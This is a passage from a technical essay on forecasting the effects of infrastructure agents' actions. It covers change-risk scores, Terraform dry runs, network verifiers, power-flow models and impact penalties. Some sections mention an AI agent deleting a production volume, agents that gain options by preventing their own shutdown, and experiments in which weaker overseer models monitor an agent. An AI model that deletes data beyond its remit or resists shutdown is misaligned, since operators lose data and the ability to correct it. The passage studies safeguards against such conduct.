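Reversing the arrows would not solve this, because the descriptions show that any virtual switch needs a network but not which of a customer's switches belong to the network an agent is about to delete. The agent needs a graph of the customer's own system to find those switches.

### Scoring the risk of a change

If an operator has records of which past changes caused incidents, it can train a model to score the risk of new changes before release. It can then hold the riskiest ones for further checks.

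Incidents are rare, which limits what a risk score can do. Suppose engineers propose 10,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful, and the operator holds the 1,000 with the highest scores. If that catches five of the harmful changes, the score is useful, because it finds half of them in a tenth of the total. But only 0.5% of the held changes are harmful, so 995 harmless changes are delayed, and the other five harmful ones still go ahead.

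One in every 200 changes the operator holds is harmful. If checking a held change takes an hour and always reveals the harm, holding changes saves time overall when an incident would take more than 200 hours of work. If the check reveals the harm only half the time, the incident would have to take more than 400 hours.

Meta's figures are close to those in this example. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) studied a risk score for diffs, Meta's name for proposed code changes. Meta used the score during periods when it had previously frozen large parts of its code, such as weekends and Black Friday. The model at the time was a logistic regression with about a dozen features, including the number of files changed, the author's experience and past incidents in the same file or folder.

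The researchers compared this model with language models that read each diff's title, test plan and changed code. They trained the language models on 855,282 diffs, 1,981 of which had caused a severe fault for users, and tested them on 181,052 later diffs, 305 of which had caused one. The best model had 13 billion parameters and had also been trained on Meta's past diffs in general. The last column of the table is derived from these numbers.

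| Share of diffs held | Faults caught by regression | Faults caught by best language model | Harmful share of diffs held by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 0.3% |

With a tenth of Meta's diffs held, the better model would have caught about 129 of the 305 faults, or one for roughly every 140 diffs held. Reading the code helped because the regression could flag a diff that only added comments if an earlier change to the same file had caused a fault.

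The labels in this study are unusually good because experts at Meta review every severe fault and identify the change that triggered it. Most researchers working on such models have to guess which change was responsible from later repairs. The best model also did well on a test of state novelty, in another part of Meta whose code was absent from its training data. When it held a tenth of the diffs there, it caught 39.4% of 160 faults, compared with 26.3% for that organization's regression model. Abreu and colleagues did not report results separately for new types of change, so the study provides little evidence about type novelty.

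Amazon's video service has tried a similar approach in place of blanket freezes on releases. Kurup (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, reports an average recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.81 on the company's data and a public data set. He found that code complexity was a better signal than the number of changed lines, which was noisy.

Kurup's scores imply a precision of about 0.79, so roughly four in five flagged changes were risky. At Meta, fewer than one in 100 flagged changes were harmful. Most of this gap probably exists because risky changes were far more common in Kurup's data, so his figures and Meta's are not comparable. If only two changes in 1,000 were harmful, a model could reach Kurup's precision and recall only by flagging fewer than one in 2,000 harmless changes.

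Microsoft's Gandalf, an older system, acts later, monitoring a release as it spreads through the Azure cloud and stopping the release if it seems to be causing failures. It can limit damage that has begun, but it does not predict damage from the change alone.

### From warnings to automatic approval

Meta now also uses its risk score to decide which changes can skip human review. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and they attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. Reviewers could not keep up, so Meta built RADAR, a system that reviews diffs and can add them to the shared code by itself.

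For most AI-written changes, RADAR first excludes sensitive code. It then requires a risk score in the lowest 50% of diffs for trusted automated sources, or the lowest 20% for others. A language model must also classify every part of the diff as a safe kind of change, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Approved diffs wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

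RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and added 331,720 of them to the code by the time of the study. Its diffs caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other diffs, and engineers reverted them a third as often.

RADAR handles only changes that already looked safe, so these numbers do not show that it reviews code better than people do. In the 2024 results, the half of the diffs that the best model rated as safer contained 11.5% of the faults, so its fault rate was about an eighth of the other half's. That difference existed without any automatic review, and RADAR's other filters narrow the selection further. Adams and colleagues warn that Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random, and that it can be hard to tell which change caused an incident when several arrive close together.

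The results show that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble. Identifying such changes may be the most practical use of a risk score for an infrastructure agent, since the operator can then reserve human attention for the rest.

### How existing gates bias the records

A record of past changes contains only the changes that went ahead, under whatever checks the operator had in place. A model trained on such a record can give a low risk score to an action that was safe only because of those checks.

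Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed database deletions would cause an incident, and an expert who reviews every proposal stops 45 of them. The record then contains 955 deletions and five incidents, a rate of about 0.5%. Configuration changes go ahead without review and cause incidents 1% of the time. A model trained on this record will rank deletions as the safer action. If the operator then lets an agent delete databases without review because the risk score is low, the incident rate for deletions will rise about tenfold, to 5%.

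Meta's gate can distort its records in a similar way. An engineer whose diff scores too high during a freeze has to wait, ask for an exception or change the diff. If the engineer fixes the diff and it causes no fault, it is recorded as a harmless change to a risky file, and the dangerous version is never recorded as a fault.

RADAR has a partial remedy. It can approve the output of a runbook (a set of standing instructions for an AI coding agent) only after the runbook has had 60 days without an incident, a minimum number of completed changes and few rejections by people. Counting rejections helps because they show harm that reviewers prevented. Requiring a minimum number of changes also addresses type novelty by excluding new runbooks until they have a history.

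Operators could also run rejected changes in a copy of the system to see what those changes would have broken, much as Su and colleagues executed risky changes for their training data.

### Why a risk score does not identify what will break

A risk score is a single number for a whole change. If the column rename scores 0.9, the operator knows that it deserves attention, but not that "invoices" and "reports" are about to fail, so nobody can use the score to update those services in advance or warn their owners.

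Most features in Meta's regression describe the change, its author and the history of the files. One records whether a file belongs to a critical service, but none lists the services that depend on it. A language model that reads the diff has more detail, but the diff does not include the code of "reports".

Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) write in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* that engineers at Meta want to know why a diff is risky and that a score alone is "not actionable". The existing explanations cite factors such as a very short test plan or earlier incidents in the same folder. The researchers therefore highlighted the two most suspicious blocks of a diff using the language model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each part of the input influences its output.

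Liu and colleagues tested this on diffs that had caused real outages and in which experts had marked the faulty lines. The two blocks covered those lines 53.85% of the time and made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average, so coverage was about twice what highlighting the same amount of code at random would give. All the test diffs were harmful, so the result doesn't show how often engineers would look for faults in harmless code because of the highlights. Liu and colleagues also don't claim that the weights show what actually determined the model's output.

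The highlights help an engineer find a mistake in the change. They are less useful when a correct change causes damage elsewhere, as Cloudflare's new database permissions did.

Meta's models would not score many of the actions that infrastructure agents take. The models score code changes before they enter the shared code, but an agent may restart a service or delete a storage volume by sending a command directly to a running system. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume this way, so a gate in code review would not have applied to the deletion.

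## Calculated consequences: dry runs, network verifiers and power-flow models

For some actions, an operator can use known rules to calculate which components will break, information that a risk score does not provide. Routers choose paths according to published protocols, and electricity divides among power lines according to physical laws. These rules also hold for actions that nobody has tried, so the calculation needs no past examples. The calculation uses a causal model of the kind described earlier, but engineers write down the mechanisms instead of learning them from data.

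Each calculation covers only some effects. A dry run lists the resources that will change, a network verifier computes where packets will go, and a power-flow model calculates the load on every line of an electricity grid.

### Dry runs

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, manages cloud resources from text files in which operators describe the resources they want. Its "plan" command is a dry run that compares the files with the existing resources and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete.

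The command that carries out the changes normally makes a new plan and asks for approval. An operator can also save a plan to a file and execute it later, an option HashiCorp intends mainly for automation. It suits an infrastructure agent because a person can review the saved plan before the agent executes that same plan.

The plan does not show how changing a resource will affect the services that use it. Suppose an agent changes a setting that forces Terraform to replace the database server from the earlier column example. The plan lists one deletion and one creation, but not the new server's address, which the cloud provider assigns only when it creates the server. A sample plan from HashiCorp marks such values "known after apply". If someone typed the old address into the settings of "reports", that service will lose its connection, but it does not appear in the plan because Terraform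 is not changing it.

HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes how a plan can also list changes that never happen. This happens when a lookup depends on a resource that is about to change. Terraform has to postpone the lookup until after the change, so it marks everything that uses the result as possibly changing, even if the result turns out to be the same.

A dry run would have helped little in the incidents described earlier. A plan for the PocketOS deletion would have listed the volume, but a reviewer would still have needed to know that it held production data. At Cloudflare, a plan would have listed the new database permissions, which the engineers intended, but not the duplicate rows that crashed the traffic software.

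Plans also go out of date. If an engineer changes a resource by hand after the agent makes its plan, the reviewer approves a plan based on the system's earlier state. The provider may also refuse a planned change, for example because the customer has reached a quota, which can leave the work half done.

### Checking every packet with a network verifier

A network verifier reads the configuration of every router in a network, calculates how the routers would forward traffic, and checks whether a stated property holds for every possible packet.

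Suppose router A connects an office to router B, which leads to 65,536 server addresses that all start with 10.0. A spare route runs from A to B through router C. Years ago, someone set up a filter on C that drops packets to the 256 addresses starting with 10.0.5. The filter has never mattered, because all traffic takes the direct link from A to B. Now an agent wants to switch off the direct link for maintenance. The operator requires that every packet from the office to an address starting with 10.0 arrives. The verifier checks this in four steps:

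1. It reads the three configurations and removes the direct link from its copy of the network.
2. It calculates the routes that the routers would then choose, which lead from A through C to B.
3. It follows the whole set of packets along this route. At C, 65,280 addresses pass the filter and 256 do not.
4. It reports that the property fails and gives an example, such as a packet to 10.0.5.20 that C's filter drops.

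An engineer who switched off the link and tested one address at random would have only a 1 in 256 chance of finding the problem. Traffic records would not help, because nobody has ever sent office traffic through C. The verifier finds the filter without trying every address separately. The filter checks only the start of an address, so the verifier can treat all 256 blocked addresses as one group.

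Batfish is an open-source verifier of this kind. Its original paper, *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, reports many violations of three properties in the configurations of two large university networks. The operators confirmed that most of the violations were errors and fixed several within a day. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, describe later improvements that made Batfish a thousand times faster, so it can analyse networks with thousands of nodes within minutes. They found that binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store large sets such as groups of packets, were especially versatile.

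Alibaba's verifier, Hoyan, checks changes to the global network that links the company's data centres. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Hoyan had been in production for more than two years and that Alibaba used it for all critical updates to that network. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives figures on the order of a hundred verification requests a week and ten prevented incidents a year. It also reports that Hoyan helped reduce the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration from 56% to 5%.

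If other kinds of incident stayed equally common while misconfiguration's share fell from 56% to 5%, there were about 96% fewer misconfiguration incidents. The reduction would be smaller if other incidents became more common. Yuan and colleagues credit Hoyan with only part of the improvement, and they work with the company that built it. Still, this is some of the best evidence that calculating consequences in advance prevents outages, because it comes from years of changes to a live network.

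A verifier's models of network devices can be inaccurate. Routers from different makers may behave differently with the same configuration, so Ye and colleagues had to keep finding and correcting errors in Hoyan's router models. A verifier built on the assumption that a router follows its configuration would also miss a bug in the router's software.

A verifier also checks only the properties that someone has written down. It could have caught Cloudflare's faulty cleanup of network addresses, for example, if Cloudflare had stated that every customer's addresses must stay reachable and had checked the job's output against that property before it took effect. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would apply the same combination of a model, a stated property and a proof to AI systems more generally.

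A packet may also have a valid route that is too busy. If the direct link carried 6 gigabits per second and the route through C can carry only 5, at least a sixth of the traffic will be lost even after someone removes the filter. Li, Ye and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reasoning about Network Traffic Load Property at Production Scale* that reachability checks had prevented most reachability errors at Alibaba, but that traffic load needed a separate check. This check needs an estimate of future traffic, which the configurations do not contain.

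### Power flow and the N-1 rule

Load is the main concern in an electricity grid. Engineers describe a grid as a set of buses, the points where generators, customers and lines connect. A power-flow calculation starts from what the generators produce and the customers consume, and finds the voltage at every bus and the power on every line. Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025), in *PF∆*, give the balance of active power, the kind that does useful work, as

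pᵢ = |vᵢ| Σⱼ |vⱼ| (Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where pᵢ is the net power that enters the grid at bus i, |v| is the size of a voltage, θ is its angle (its timing within the alternating-current cycle), and G and B are constants that follow from the electrical properties of the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltages.

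A common simplification, the DC approximation, ignores reactive power and differences in the size of the voltages. The flow on a line then depends only on the angles at its two ends and on the line's reactance x, a measure of how much it impedes alternating current:

flow from i to j = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x.

Three equal lines connect buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle. Generators feed 90 MW into bus 1, customers take 90 MW out at bus 3, and nobody uses power at bus 2. Whatever flows into bus 2 must flow out again, so the voltage angle there lies halfway between the angles at the other two buses. The angle difference across each line of the detour through bus 2 is therefore half that across the direct line, so the direct line carries 60 MW and the detour 30 MW.

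The N-1 rule requires a grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. Suppose each line can carry 80 MW:

| Line | All lines in service | Line 1–3 open | Line 1–2 open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (direct) | 60 MW | open | 90 MW |
| 1–2 | 30 MW | 90 MW | open |
| 2–3 | 30 MW | 90 MW | 0 MW |

Opening the direct line would overload both lines of the detour by 12.5%. An agent that looked at current measurements would see no problem, because with all three lines in service, the busiest one is at only 75% of its limit. This grid breaks the N-1 rule at 90 MW and satisfies it only up to 80 MW, because the loss of any line can leave a single path for all the power.

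The operator can use the same equations to predict the effect of a new line before building it. With a second direct line equal to the first, the two direct lines would carry 36 MW each and the detour 18 MW. If one direct line is then lost, the flows return to the original 60 and 30 MW. If the detour is lost instead, each direct line carries 45 MW. The grid would therefore satisfy the N-1 rule for line outages at 90 MW.

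Real grids have far more cases to check. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single losses and 499,500 pairs. Rivera and colleagues write that operators may have to solve thousands of cases every five minutes, and that they use the DC approximation because solving the full equations takes too long. A state that passes a check based on this approximation can still violate voltage limits.

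The usual way to solve the full equations is the Newton-Raphson method. It starts with a guess at the voltages, measures how far the power at each bus is from balance, corrects the guess and repeats. Sometimes it never settles on a solution. In the tests by Rivera and colleagues, which included some grids close to their maximum load, it succeeded in 95.2% of cases with 57 buses, 65.7% with 118 and 43.4% with 500. It failed with 2,000 buses. Every attempt started with all voltages equal, so an operator who started from the latest known state of the grid might do better.

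Power-flow equations describe the steady state after a change but leave out how equipment and people respond. Protective relays automatically disconnect overloaded lines to prevent damage. In the triangle, if the agent opened the direct line and a relay then opened line 1–2, all the customers at bus 3 would be cut off. Whether this happens depends on the relay's settings and on how quickly an operator reduces the load.

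### Learned approximations of power flow

A learned model can produce a power-flow solution in a single step, so researchers hope it will make large numbers of cases practical to solve. Many of these models are graph neural networks, which pass information along the lines between neighbouring buses. Power flow is also a clear test of learned prediction on untried actions, since researchers can calculate the correct answer for any outage or new layout.

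Rivera and colleagues measured how far the predicted voltages leave the power at each bus out of balance, on a relative scale on which zero is perfect. The table shows the average imbalance for their most accurate model, CANOS-PF, on a standard test grid with 118 buses:

| Training data | Intact grid | One outage | Two outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact grid only | 0.027 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Intact grid and single outages | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.077 |
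| Intact grid, single and double outages | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.063 |

A model trained only on the intact grid had an error 26 times as large after one outage. Training on single outages removed most of the added error and helped the model predict the effects of pairs of outages that were not in its training data, a form of combination novelty. All three versions of the model were trained on the same number of examples, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples.

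The model did much worse on other grids. The version trained on all kinds of outage had an average error of 0.056 after one outage on the grid it was trained on, compared with 1.8 on a grid with 57 buses and 23 on one with 500. When Newton-Raphson found a solution, its error was about 0.00001 or less.

The learned models were not always faster either. For a case with 118 buses and one outage, CANOS-PF took 36 milliseconds, while Newton-Raphson averaged 16. The two ran on different hardware, and Newton-Raphson's average excludes the cases it could not solve, which usually took longer. PowerFlowNet, the fastest learned model, took about 6 milliseconds but was less accurate.

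Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) have since tried to make learned models work on unfamiliar grids. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, they trained models on grids with 30 to 118 buses and tested them on one with 500. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training reduced CANOS-PF's error on the large grid by up to 54.6%. Training on three small grids together was no better than training on the best single one, and randomly removing more lines and generators did not consistently help.

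In these tests, the imbalance at the worst bus was also up to 45 times the average, and in one case it was 775 when the average was 17. An operator who wants to know whether an action will overload a particular line needs the error at that line, not the average. Only the best version of CANOS-PF nearly matched the worst-case error of a model trained directly on the large grid.

*MxGPS* (2026) reports another comparison, in which the models with the smallest errors on familiar grids lost the most accuracy on four unfamiliar ones. The voltage error of one model, GNS-kit, nearly tripled from 0.0064 to 0.0187, while that of MxGPS rose from 0.0218 to 0.0303. GNS-kit was still more accurate on the unfamiliar grids, so a smaller loss of accuracy does not by itself make a model the better choice.

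In *Hierarchical GNNs for power flow* (2026), the models were trained only briefly, on three grids, and all had larger errors on two unfamiliar grids than a reference based on simple averages. Their errors were between 5.4 and 7.8 on one grid, compared with 1.3 for the reference, and between 12.2 and 13.9 on the other, compared with 0.9.

Results are better when the model has been trained on the same grid and only the outage is new. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) studies a related problem, finding the cheapest way to run the generators within the grid's limits. A model trained only on intact grids stayed within 3% of the lowest possible cost after single outages on two datasets. On a harder 118-bus dataset, the gap was 6.9%.

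### Why a new line is harder than an outage

Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, tested three foundation models, which are trained on many grids and meant to work on new ones. GENCO predicts power flow, while LUMINA and GridSFM predict the cheapest way to run the generators. The paper compares them with the DC approximation, because a learned model is of little use if this quick calculation is more accurate. The table gives each model's error divided by the DC approximation's error, so values above 1 mean that the model did worse.

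| Model and test | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GENCO tuned to the 118-bus grid, some lines ten times longer | 0.13 | more than 2 |
| LUMINA on the 118-bus grid, some lines six times longer | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| LUMINA on a 2,000-bus grid at its maximum load | 0.4 | 16 |
| LUMINA on an unseen grid similar to its training grids | 0.2 | 17 |

GridSFM was more robust to longer lines and higher loads, but on the unseen grid least like its training grids, its error was ten times that of the DC approximation. Without extra training on the target grid, GENCO did worse than the DC approximation on every grid in that comparison, even one from its original training data.

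Jolotia and Pareek also added lines. This is close to a test of type novelty, because none of the models had been trained on an added line. The tuned GENCO model's error rose by a factor of up to 5.5 after lines were removed and up to 20 after one was added, but stayed below that of the DC approximation.

The triangle helps explain why. Under the DC approximation, each line has a weight that measures how easily it carries power. If every line in the triangle starts with a weight of 1, an outage reduces a line's weight to 0, so any mixture of intact grids and grids with outages has weights between 0 and 1. Adding a second direct line between buses 1 and 3 raises the weight between them to 2, which is outside the range that training on outages could cover.

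Longer lines can cause the same problem. A line m times as long has a weight of 1/m, so doubling the length of 12 lines removes as much total weight as six outages. GENCO's training grids lacked at most one line each. Lengthening 12 lines therefore stays within the range of the training data only if

12 × (1 − 1/m) ≤ 1,

which means that the lines can be at most 9% longer. Jolotia and Pareek treat this argument as an indication only, because it relies on the DC approximation.

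GridSFM also shows that the error in generation cost, a common measure of these models' quality, can stay low even when their settings push generators far beyond their limits. After a short line was added under heavy load, the three nearest generators exceeded their reactive power limits by an average of 482% of the permitted range, up from 23%. The cost error stayed at 1.1%.

*A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) provides contrary evidence, reporting accurate power-flow results on unseen grids, including systems with 25,000 and 70,000 buses. Its method combines a learned description of the grid with two physics-based components, so its accuracy may come partly from calculation. According to Jolotia and Pareek, only the part that produces the description is public, which makes the full method hard for others to check.

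### Learned controllers that simulate before they switch

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how equipment connects inside a substation. This is cheap, but the number of possible arrangements is enormous. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for learned controllers, operators currently choose such actions by hand, based on what has worked before. The Dutch grid operator TenneT has a tool called GridOptions that calculates the effects of many arrangements and suggests which to use. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) states that simple switching strategies from this tool could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%. However, the tool covers only eight substations and is fast enough only for day-ahead planning.

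Researchers train faster controllers in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator of grid operations. The simulator advances in five-minute steps and has a function for simulating a proposed action, according to *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025). A controller can use this function to check the predicted load on every line before it switches anything. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that many controllers simulate actions first, and proposes a learned risk score to avoid the computation this requires. Simulating actions first resembles using a digital twin, a running model updated with data to match a particular system, as the agent safeguard GuardedAct does.

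De Jong and colleagues measured how much a simulation helps a controller on a 14-bus grid. They trained neural networks to copy two expert programs that choose actions by simulating many options. The table shows the percentage of days that each controller completed without the grid failing. The last two columns show results when random lines went out of service twice a day.

| Controller | No outages | Outages of lines seen in training | Outages of lines not seen in training |
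|---|---|---|---|
| No switching at all | 59.8% | 46.6% | 54.2% |
| Best learned network, acting directly | 96.7% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Same network, with each action simulated first | 99.4% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| Same network, with an N-1 search when a line is overloaded | 100% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| N-1 search only | 100% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

When a simulation predicted that an action would push a line beyond its limit, the controller did nothing instead. Without outages, this check reduced the share of failed days from 3.3% to about 0.7%. With random outages, it prevented only a little over a quarter of the failures, probably because the simulation could not predict which line would fail next. The N-1 search addresses this by choosing the action that keeps the grid safest if any one line fails.

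The unseen outages were easier than the familiar ones to begin with, since even a controller that never switched anything completed more days, so the completion rates in this table understate the effect of unfamiliarity. A network trained on those particular outages completed 92.7% of the days without simulation and 95.0% with it. Unfamiliarity therefore lowered completion by about 4.7 percentage points without simulation and 3.5 with it. The networks' accuracy in copying the expert's exact choice dropped more, from 78.5% on familiar outages to 65.1% on unseen ones, and from 76.6% to 34.7% for an ordinary neural network that does not use the grid's layout. A wrong copy need not cause a failure, because there is often more than one good action.

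A learned network took about 4 milliseconds to make a decision, or about 16 with one simulation, while a full N-1 search took 4.7 seconds. On a small grid, even the full search would fit easily into a five-minute step. But Rivera and colleagues note that one substation in a grid with 118 buses can have 65,000 arrangements. At 12 milliseconds per simulation, trying them all would take 13 minutes, and each simulation of the larger grid would probably take longer. It therefore makes sense to have a learned network propose a few actions and then to simulate only those.

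A rehearsal can omit the automatic line disconnections that cause a blackout. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* lists several ways to simulate an action, and they do not all follow the same rules. The Simulator class does not disconnect lines that exceed their limits, according to Grid2Op's documentation. It also ignores the waiting time required between switching actions. If an agent opened the direct line in the triangle, this simulation would show 90 MW on the detour and customers still supplied. In the real grid, a relay might disconnect the detour and cut off those customers. De Jong and colleagues ran both the rehearsals and the final tests in Grid2Op, so their results do not show how well a rehearsal matches a physical grid.

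### How calculation and learning fail

The two approaches fail under different conditions:

| Problem | Calculation | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tried the action | No problem if the rules cover it | Error may grow many times over |
| The description of the system is wrong or out of date | Wrong forecast | Wrong forecast |
| The effect comes from a bug, a relay or a person that the model leaves out | Missed | Missed, unless the training data contain similar cases |
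| There is no valid solution | The solver usually stops without one | May give an answer anyway |

The last row matters most for an agent that acts on its own. When Newton-Raphson fails to converge, the agent knows that it has no forecast and can call a person, although it does not know why the method failed. But GridSFM still gave answers when Jolotia and Pareek raised the load to 10% above the highest level that has a permitted solution.

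A calculation can also be wrong because its inputs are wrong, with no sign of the error in the result. Suppose the triangle carries 70 MW and line 1–2 is out for repair, but the operator's model still shows it in service. The calculation predicts that opening the direct line will put 70 MW on the detour, which is within the limit of 80 MW. In reality the detour is unavailable, so opening the direct line would cut off bus 3. A recent measurement of the flow on line 1–2 would reveal the error, so an agent should check the model's current state against measurements before trusting its forecast.

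A learned model can be wrong even when its inputs are accurate, if they leave out something relevant. LUMINA's inputs do not include a line's reactance, so its predictions stayed the same however long the lines became. Checking whether its predicted voltages balance the power at each bus did not reveal the growing error, because the imbalance was 136 MW at every length, including the original.

Learned models and exact solvers can be combined by using the model's answer as the solver's starting guess. A bad guess then slows the solver or makes it fail visibly, but the agent does not act on the guess. Jolotia and Pareek cite a published test on a 10,000-bus grid in which the solver never converged when it started from GridSFM's answers. *A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025) describes a version that needs less computation, in which a single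 calculated correction follows the learned prediction. It remained reasonably accurate in tests on 100 single-line outages.

Most software systems have no equivalent of the power-flow equations, which use a few measured constants to calculate how a power line responds to any change in load. How "invoices" responds to a missing column depends on its code, so an operator still has to test it.

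## Formal proposals for limiting impact

A network verifier checks only the properties that someone has written down, and nobody can write down every kind of damage an infrastructure agent might do. Some researchers have therefore looked for general measures of impact that penalize an agent for any large change. Others try to prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

### Penalties for lost options

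Suppose a service has stopped, and the only copy of its data is on one volume. An agent can restart the service, or delete the volume and let the service start with an empty one. Both actions clear the alert, so an agent rewarded only for clearing alerts has no reason to prefer the restart.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for putting states of the system out of reach. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the state s after the action with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

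d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching x from s.

The service has four possible states, since it can be running or stopped, with or without its data. The agent can still reach all four whether it does nothing or restarts the service, so the penalty for the restart is 0. After the deletion, it can no longer reach the two states with data, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If clearing the alert earns 1 point and the penalty has a weight of 1, the restart scores 1 and the deletion scores 0.5.

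Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compares goals instead of states. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the agent's task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing and R for the reward from the task itself, the agent's score is

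R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The values in this table are invented:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Restart | Delete the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce a report from the stored data | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Copy the data to another server | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Make room for a large new file | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The restart changes these values by 0.1 in total and the deletion by 2.1. The values for doing nothing add up to 2.5, so with λ = 1 the restart scores 1 − 0.1/2.5 = 0.96 and the deletion scores 1 − 2.1/2.5 = 0.16.

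The penalty counts the extra room for a file against the deletion, even though that room is a gain. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because an agent gains options by preventing its own shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

Neither penalty forbids any action. If the restart failed and only the deletion could clear the alert, the agent would delete the volume, because deleting it scores 0.16 and doing nothing scores 0. The operator would have to raise λ above about 1.2 to prevent this. Krakovna and colleagues want this flexibility because some tasks require irreversible steps, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

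### From grid games to language-model agents

The early tests used gridworlds, small games in which an agent moves across a board of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it aside or into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. An older measure, based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline state exactly, gave both pushes the maximum penalty, so the agent had no reason to avoid the corner. Relative reachability gives the corner a higher penalty because it makes more states unreachable.

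Turner and colleagues tested five such games with randomly generated auxiliary goals. They had expected to need an enormous number if these were unrelated to the damage, but five goals were enough. Their explanation is that very different goals tend to depend on the same options. This would help an operator who cannot say in advance what the data on a volume are for.

Neither formula scales easily. A system with 40 components, each working or broken, has about 1.1 trillion states. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that these measures are restricted to relatively simple environments because they require observable states. Advanced agents, it notes, work in environments that nobody can fully observe.

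*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from other models, called overseers. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The penalty's weight, λ, automatically rises after each harmful action and falls after each harmless one, which steers the average rate of harm towards a target the operator chooses.

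They tested this on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which the player can gain rewards by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each watched for one kind of wrongdoing. The table shows the results for one game, from ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
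| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths without reducing reward, while the strictest reduced reward by about a quarter. In a separate test on software repairs, weaker overseers also kept a stronger agent's rate of unsafe changes near the target, but the agent completed fewer repairs.

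The target applies to a long-run average. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with a target of 1% can do harm 100 times and still meet it, and one of those harmful actions might delete the only copy of a database. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a test of a simpler penalty. Language-model agents could do favours for one another, but some favours were traps that could harm an absent team. Penalising this harm cut the share of granted trap favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also lowered the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers had specified the harm to penalise, so the experiment does not show that agents would avoid harms nobody had thought of.

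The same researchers gave the agents automatic reports of the errors their earlier changes had caused downstream. The results suggest that these reports help agents find safer ways to grant a favour instead of refusing it.

None of these tests took place on live infrastructure. A benchmark such as SABENCH, from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), could at least measure whether a penalty reduces damage by agents that use office tools. Its 201 tasks give agents ordinary instructions and check whether each change was authorized.

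### The penalty needs a forecast

Every number in the table of auxiliary goals is a forecast, so the penalty is only as accurate as the agent's knowledge of what the action does. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem in their gridworld experiments. They gave their planning agents perfect models of the games, and another version of their agent learned the values by playing 6,000 rounds, the first 4,000 with random moves. Operators have no perfect model of their systems, and they cannot let an agent delete volumes at random to learn what happens.

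An agent might wrongly believe that the volume belongs to a test environment and that production has its own copy of the data. It would then forecast that the deletion leaves the first two goals in the table unchanged. The penalized change would shrink from 2.1 to 0.3, and the deletion's score would rise from 0.16 to 0.88. The operator would have to raise λ above 8.3 to rule out the deletion, but would not know to do so.

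Overseers can make the same mistake. Overman and Bayati show that their agent avoids all harmful actions once

λ ≥ B / κ,

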